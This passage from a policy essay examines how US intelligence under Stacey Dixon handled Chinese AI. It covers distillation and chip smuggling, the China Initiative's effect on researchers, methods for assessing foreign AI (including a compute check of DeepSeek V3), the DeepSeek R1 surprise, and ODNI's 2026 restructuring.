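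NCSC relies mostly on persuasion because it cannot order a startup to turn down an investor. Its supply chain materials include papers on machine learning and semiconductors, according to ODNI's *Mission Statement*. Bill Evanina, who directed the centre until early 2021, thought such warnings had explained too little. He told senators in August 2021 that officials called Huawei a national security threat but did "not officially explain to America why" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence). His complaint also applies to some of Dixon's speech, because a professor who hears that a partnership is only "seemingly legitimate" needs to know what to look for.

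### The April 2026 hearing

The House Select Committee on China returned to the theft of American AI on 16 April 2026. Its three witnesses agreed that China was acquiring American technology illicitly but disagreed about how much this explained.

Mahmood emphasized distillation most, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He cited Anthropic's report that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. He said that Chinese AI development was "largely founded" on distillation, and argued that this may explain why the best Chinese models stay about seven months behind. But he granted that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

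Chan said distillation was serious but could not fully explain China's progress. He pointed to published Chinese research that American specialists recognise as original, including ways to run models with less computing power. His account seems the better supported of the two. A steady gap could also come from Chinese companies reading American papers, hiring well and working with fewer chips.

The third witness, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, thought chips mattered most. Alperovitch (2026) described a series of smuggling prosecutions, the largest against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that he and two others worked to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company, in a scheme that produced about $2.5 billion in sales. The committee's investigation, published the same day, found that China also buys large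 volumes of advanced AI chips legally (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026).

Checking suppliers, the remedy Dixon proposed, protects an agency from what it buys. It would not address much of this, because customers carry out distillation and chip smuggling. Alperovitch therefore wanted cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

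The evidence also weakens Dixon's warning about running faster. A company that learns by distilling a rival's model depends on that rival staying ahead, and would need abilities of its own to overtake it. Chan wanted to keep export controls but focus mostly on American progress, including by giving more computing power to university researchers, who have far less than companies do.

### The cost to research

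Security measures can also drive away researchers. Mahmood told the House committee that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. He presented this as a danger, because Chinese law requires citizens to help the state's intelligence services. But if those researchers left, American institutions would lose more than a third of their top AI researchers.

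The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the main test of this worry. The department set it up to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *MIT Technology Review* examined the cases in December 2021 and found that almost 90 percent of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, though some cases were still open.

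In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues studied the effects by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021 to 2022. About 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Affiliations on published papers also showed that a growing number of scientists of Chinese origin were moving back to China.

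The survey may overstate the fear, since worried people have more reason to answer. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably also explain some of the departures. And people who think about leaving don't necessarily go. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. But a scientist who stays and stops applying for federal grants is also a loss, and counts of departures don't include it.

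Warner had raised the matter at Dixon's confirmation hearing in July 2021, though with her fellow nominee Olsen rather than with Dixon. He told Olsen that the Justice Department had in the past failed even to meet regularly with Chinese American groups. He said these citizens "need to have their rights protected" and "need to be part of this" (Senate Intelligence Committee). Two weeks later he told another hearing that keeping talented people out could not be the answer to Chinese spying. Olsen ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in its prosecutions, but that it had created a harmful perception of a lower standard for people with ties to China.

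In her 2024 speech, Dixon asked for ideas on "the right balance" between an innovative technology sector and "the security we must have". She did not say where that balance lay or mention foreign-born researchers. Her words would fit either a rule that every scientist must disclose foreign funding or closer scrutiny of scientists born in China. Both policies might uncover hidden foreign ties, but singling out Chinese-born scientists would give thousands of people who have done nothing wrong a reason to work elsewhere.

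## Judging foreign AI progress and using AI in intelligence work

When American intelligence officials call AI a priority, they may mean that their analysts should use it, for example to search satellite images for new missile sites, or that analysts should assess how good other countries' AI is. An agency can do one well and the other badly. Dixon talked mostly about AI as a tool for her own agencies.

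### AI as an analyst's tool

The agencies collect far more images, intercepted messages and documents than their staff can read. In her written answers of 2021, Dixon told the Senate Intelligence Committee that improving analysis depended on better "data discovery, tagging, and processing using artificial intelligence and machine learning". For example, a model might label every ship in a year of satellite images of a port, so an analyst who hears about a suspicious cargo can find the right ship in minutes. She also listed AI first among ways to improve collection, again for processing large amounts of data.

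Dixon expected much of the technology to come from companies. She wrote that the growth of commercial computing power and data collection was "driving the government away from government-specific solutions", and that the agencies should embrace what was on the market. She also wanted them to put research breakthroughs into use sooner and to be more open with one another about the research they paid for.

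Dixon also said a "stable funding base" was crucial for research partners in universities, companies and government. Stable funding is hard to combine with buying whatever works best this year, especially since she told the senators in another answer that there was no expectation of more money. She had funded such research as director of IARPA, but she did not say which aim should take priority.

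At the GEOINT conference in April 2022, Dixon described a pilot programme called Unity, which combines different kinds of intelligence, such as imagery and intercepted signals. According to Trajectory Magazine, she said its machine learning models would help analysts "sift through enormous quantities of noise". Two years later, she told the same conference that agencies can apply AI to their data only when they can integrate that data. If one agency files a building under its coordinates and another files it under its owner's name, a model may never connect the two records.

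In her 2023 keynote, Dixon presented ODNI's new data strategy, published that July, as a way to prepare data for AI. She also addressed public distrust, saying that "there's a lot of suspicion of the Intelligence Community", as GovCon Wire reported, and cited the agencies' use of commercially bought data as a cause of concern. Data brokers sell records such as the locations of people's phones, and an agency may be able to buy records that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand. AI makes this more worrying because a model can search records of millions of people's movements, which are too many for any office to read by hand.

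Dixon said ODNI would publish a framework for using such data, and it did so in May 2024. That promise is easier to check than most in her speeches, though outsiders can't easily see whether the agencies follow the framework.

### What she said about other countries' AI

Dixon came closest to discussing foreign AI in her April 2024 speech on supply chains, when she listed AI among the fields that China plans to lead. She did not say how much progress China had made. At GEOINT twelve days later, she warned that people could already make convincing fake images and that "some have the intent" to use them to undermine trust. She did not mention AI or name a country in that passage.

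Her 2021 answers are more useful here because some of what she wrote about analysis in general applies to judging a foreign country's AI.

### How analysts judge a country's AI

An analyst must first decide what to measure, because China could have the second-best AI model in the world, the most factories using AI and an army that barely uses it. "How good is Chinese AI?" is therefore too vague a question. Analysts can later check their answer to a more specific one, such as "Will a Chinese company match the best American reasoning model within six months?"

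The analyst then gathers several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead:

| Evidence | Where analysts can find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade records, satellite images of data centres, intercepted orders | Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad are missing from official figures |
| Talent | Research papers, job advertisements | Good researchers may lack computing power |
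| Money | Company accounts, state subsidies | Officials may announce more than they spend |
| Published models | Downloads and websites, which anyone can test | Companies can train a model to do well on known tests, or hold back a better one |
| Secret work | Human sources, intercepted messages | A source may exaggerate, and finding nothing does not prove there is nothing |

The next step is to check these against one another. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is a good example. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours at a cost of $5.6 million. Many readers found this hard to believe, but an analyst could test it with public figures.

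A common rule estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in use at each step, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The claimed 2.8 million chip-hours equal about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its rated speed with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek mostly used. An H800 can readily achieve either fraction, so the claim is plausible.

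The $5.6 million is much less informative. It is the cost of renting the chips for that training at $2 an hour each, and it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. An analyst who took the smaller figure as the cost of catching up with American companies would have overestimated how many others could afford to do it.

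Finally, the analyst has to state a judgment and how certain it is. The intelligence community's analytic standards give probability terms fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts state their confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is. An analyst might write that a Chinese company will likely match the American model within six months, but with low confidence because the estimate of the company's chips comes from a single source.

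Dixon told the senators that the agencies were not doing this well. ODNI's 2020 review of analysis found that it was strong on relevance but weak on expressing uncertainty, and she wrote that conveying the degree of confidence in a judgment would greatly improve it. The review covered all kinds of analysis, and she did not apply it to AI. But the weakness would be especially harmful there, because much of the evidence is indirect and the technology changes within months. A minister or president who reads that China is "close behind" can't tell whether to expect a rival model in weeks or in years, and nobody can check later whether the analyst was right.

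She also wanted the agencies to have more contact with academics, companies and foreign partners, who could challenge analysts' thinking. At GEOINT in 2022 she said the best minds on climate and health security "are not always in government". This is even more true of AI, since most people who have trained leading models work for the companies that sell them. But a company that wants less regulation has a reason to make Chinese rivals look close, so analysts would have to consult several companies and allow for their interests.

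### How foreign AI becomes a priority

Analysts need time to apply even a good method. The president sets broad intelligence priorities, and the director turns them into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking of subjects and of the countries and groups they concern. Agencies use the ranking to decide how to use their satellites, intercept stations, spies and analysts. ODNI's national intelligence managers, each responsible for a region or subject, draw up strategies and recommend investments. Dixon's Deputies Committee then allocates the resources.

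The ranking matters because demand for collection exceeds supply, as Dixon wrote in 2021. She explained that moving resources to one place means taking them from another. She would have liked a budget large enough to cover both immediate threats and subjects "that are lower risk now" but could become threats later. For most of her tenure, a small Chinese AI company would have fallen into the second group and would have had to compete with the war in Ukraine for attention.

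A 2022 executive order on signals intelligence forbids U.S. intelligence agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. The agencies may study a Chinese model to judge its implications for national security, but not to help an American rival copy it.

President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, issued on 24 October 2024, changed what ODNI had to do. Its premise was that advances in the most capable AI would have significant implications for national security "in the near future", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). ODNI had several tasks under the memorandum:

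- Within 90 days, it had to review the priorities framework with the National Security Council staff and recommend changes, so that the agencies would better detect foreign intelligence threats to American AI and the chip industry.
- Within 180 days, it had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the likeliest ways for foreigners to disrupt them.
- With the Defense Department, it had to set up a working group on how their agencies buy AI.

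These tasks are about protecting and using American AI, and none calls for a regular estimate of how good Chinese AI is. The memorandum's classified annex on countering adversaries' uses of AI may have asked for more. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that an earlier executive order had told officials to cover adversaries' potential uses of the technology.

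The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025. By then the United States had a new president, and DeepSeek had released R1.

### DeepSeek and the question of warning

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025, the day Dixon became acting director. The company claimed that R1 beat o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several tests. On 27 January, two days after Dixon was replaced, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. The episode is a test of the system Dixon helped to run, but it provides almost no evidence about her own judgment of Chinese AI.

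Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece from early 2025, argued that analysts could have anticipated it from open sources. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, describing its offices and its aim of building general AI. Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, towards computing costs. An analyst who followed such policies would have known to watch the city's companies.

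These clues are weaker than the piece suggests. Many Chinese cities subsidise AI, and many Chinese startups receive flattering coverage, so an analyst following them would also have found dozens of companies that failed. The piece also cites an office of 1,950 square metres, which would be ordinary for a successful startup anywhere.

But DeepSeek's own releases were better evidence. In May 2024, it published its V2 model with a paper explaining how the model ran so cheaply, and Chinese competitors cut their prices in response. In November, it put a preview of R1 online, where anyone could test its reasoning. By Christmas, an analyst using only public information could have written that a Chinese company would likely match o1 within a few months. I therefore think the criticism is right about what open sources could have shown, but because of these releases rather than the subsidies and the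 office.

It is unclear whether the agencies missed DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief acknowledged that much of their work is classified, and noted reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. It inferred from the officials' surprise that this early interest had not led the agencies to issue a warning. They may have failed to notice the company, but they could also have written a warning that busy officials did not read during a change of administration, or described R1 accurately without predicting how investors would react. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, so an accurate report might have seemed too unremarkable to pass on to the president.

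The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Analysts need more time and expertise if they did not notice DeepSeek, but hiring more of them won't help if they noticed it and officials ignored them. Congress could find out which happened by reading the classified reports from late 2024, which the public cannot see.

The article also complained that intelligence experts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before approaching American companies, because the agencies treated such contact as foreign intelligence collection. If so, Dixon's call for more contact had not solved the problem by the end of her tenure. Some hurdles are reasonable, since a company may find it hard to refuse a spy agency's request and may hold data about millions of Americans. But a researcher doesn't need to hand over customer data to explain why a published Chinese training method works, and rules that treat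 such a conversation like a request for that data seem too strict.

The article also wanted yearly public assessments of which technologies matter most, and a stronger technology office within ODNI.

### ODNI's technology office and the cuts of 2026

That office, now called the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, dates from 2023, when Dixon was principal deputy. Its first director was to give policymakers a consolidated view of trends and "comparative advantages in emerging technologies", according to ODNI's *Assistant DNI, Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology*. The office is probably the clearest sign that ODNI under Haines and Dixon treated foreign technology as a subject in its own right, however much or little Dixon's speeches covered it.

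The Trump administration has since enlarged its role. ODNI now puts it in charge of coordinating intelligence on AI, quantum technology and supply chains, and has moved IARPA into it. In October 2026 the office asked companies for ideas for a platform that would combine government and commercial data on businesses, as MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform* reported. The platform would automatically recognise when records under different names refer to the same company, which could help an analyst spot a front company buying restricted chips. ODNI may later add large language models to it. The office does not expect to deploy the platform until 2027 or 2028 and has not committed to a contract.

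The rest of ODNI has shrunk. Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut its staff by more than 40 percent. In June 2026 Pulte removed roughly 50 people, dismissing six and sending the rest back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. A source told the network that the staff had no tasks or outdated ones. Dixon had served on loan to ODNI herself, and in 2021 she defended the practice, saying that such officers represent their agencies' views and can draw on colleagues there. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* that by late July Pulte was carrying out a fifth round of dismissals and had announced a 30 percent reduction in staff. Pulte did not disclose how many people the round affected.

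The CIA and other agencies do most of the collection and analysis, so the cuts at ODNI are more likely to affect coordination than how closely the government watches Chinese AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September 2026 that competing with China required a more technical workforce and different intelligence targets, according to MeriTalk. DiMolfetta reported in June that the cuts had reached one of ODNI's key coordinating functions. Someone still has to do that work, such as reconciling the CIA's view of a Chinese company with the Treasury's.

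Clayton, who became director after those cuts, told senators in July that AI was an opportunity and a threat, and that intelligence assessments should pay more attention to economic effects (IANS, *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus*, 2026). On 4 October, President Trump chose him to lead a new AI task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force". The group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group has concentrated on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

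The appointment could make it easier for ODNI to learn from AI companies, whose executives now have good reason to talk to Clayton. It also gives him a stake in his analysts' conclusions, since an estimate that China is two months behind would strengthen the case for being lenient with American companies, while an estimate of two years would weaken it. Unlike Dixon, who said she did not set policy, Clayton now both informs and sets AI policy, so his analysts may find it harder to give him an estimate that conflicts with his own.
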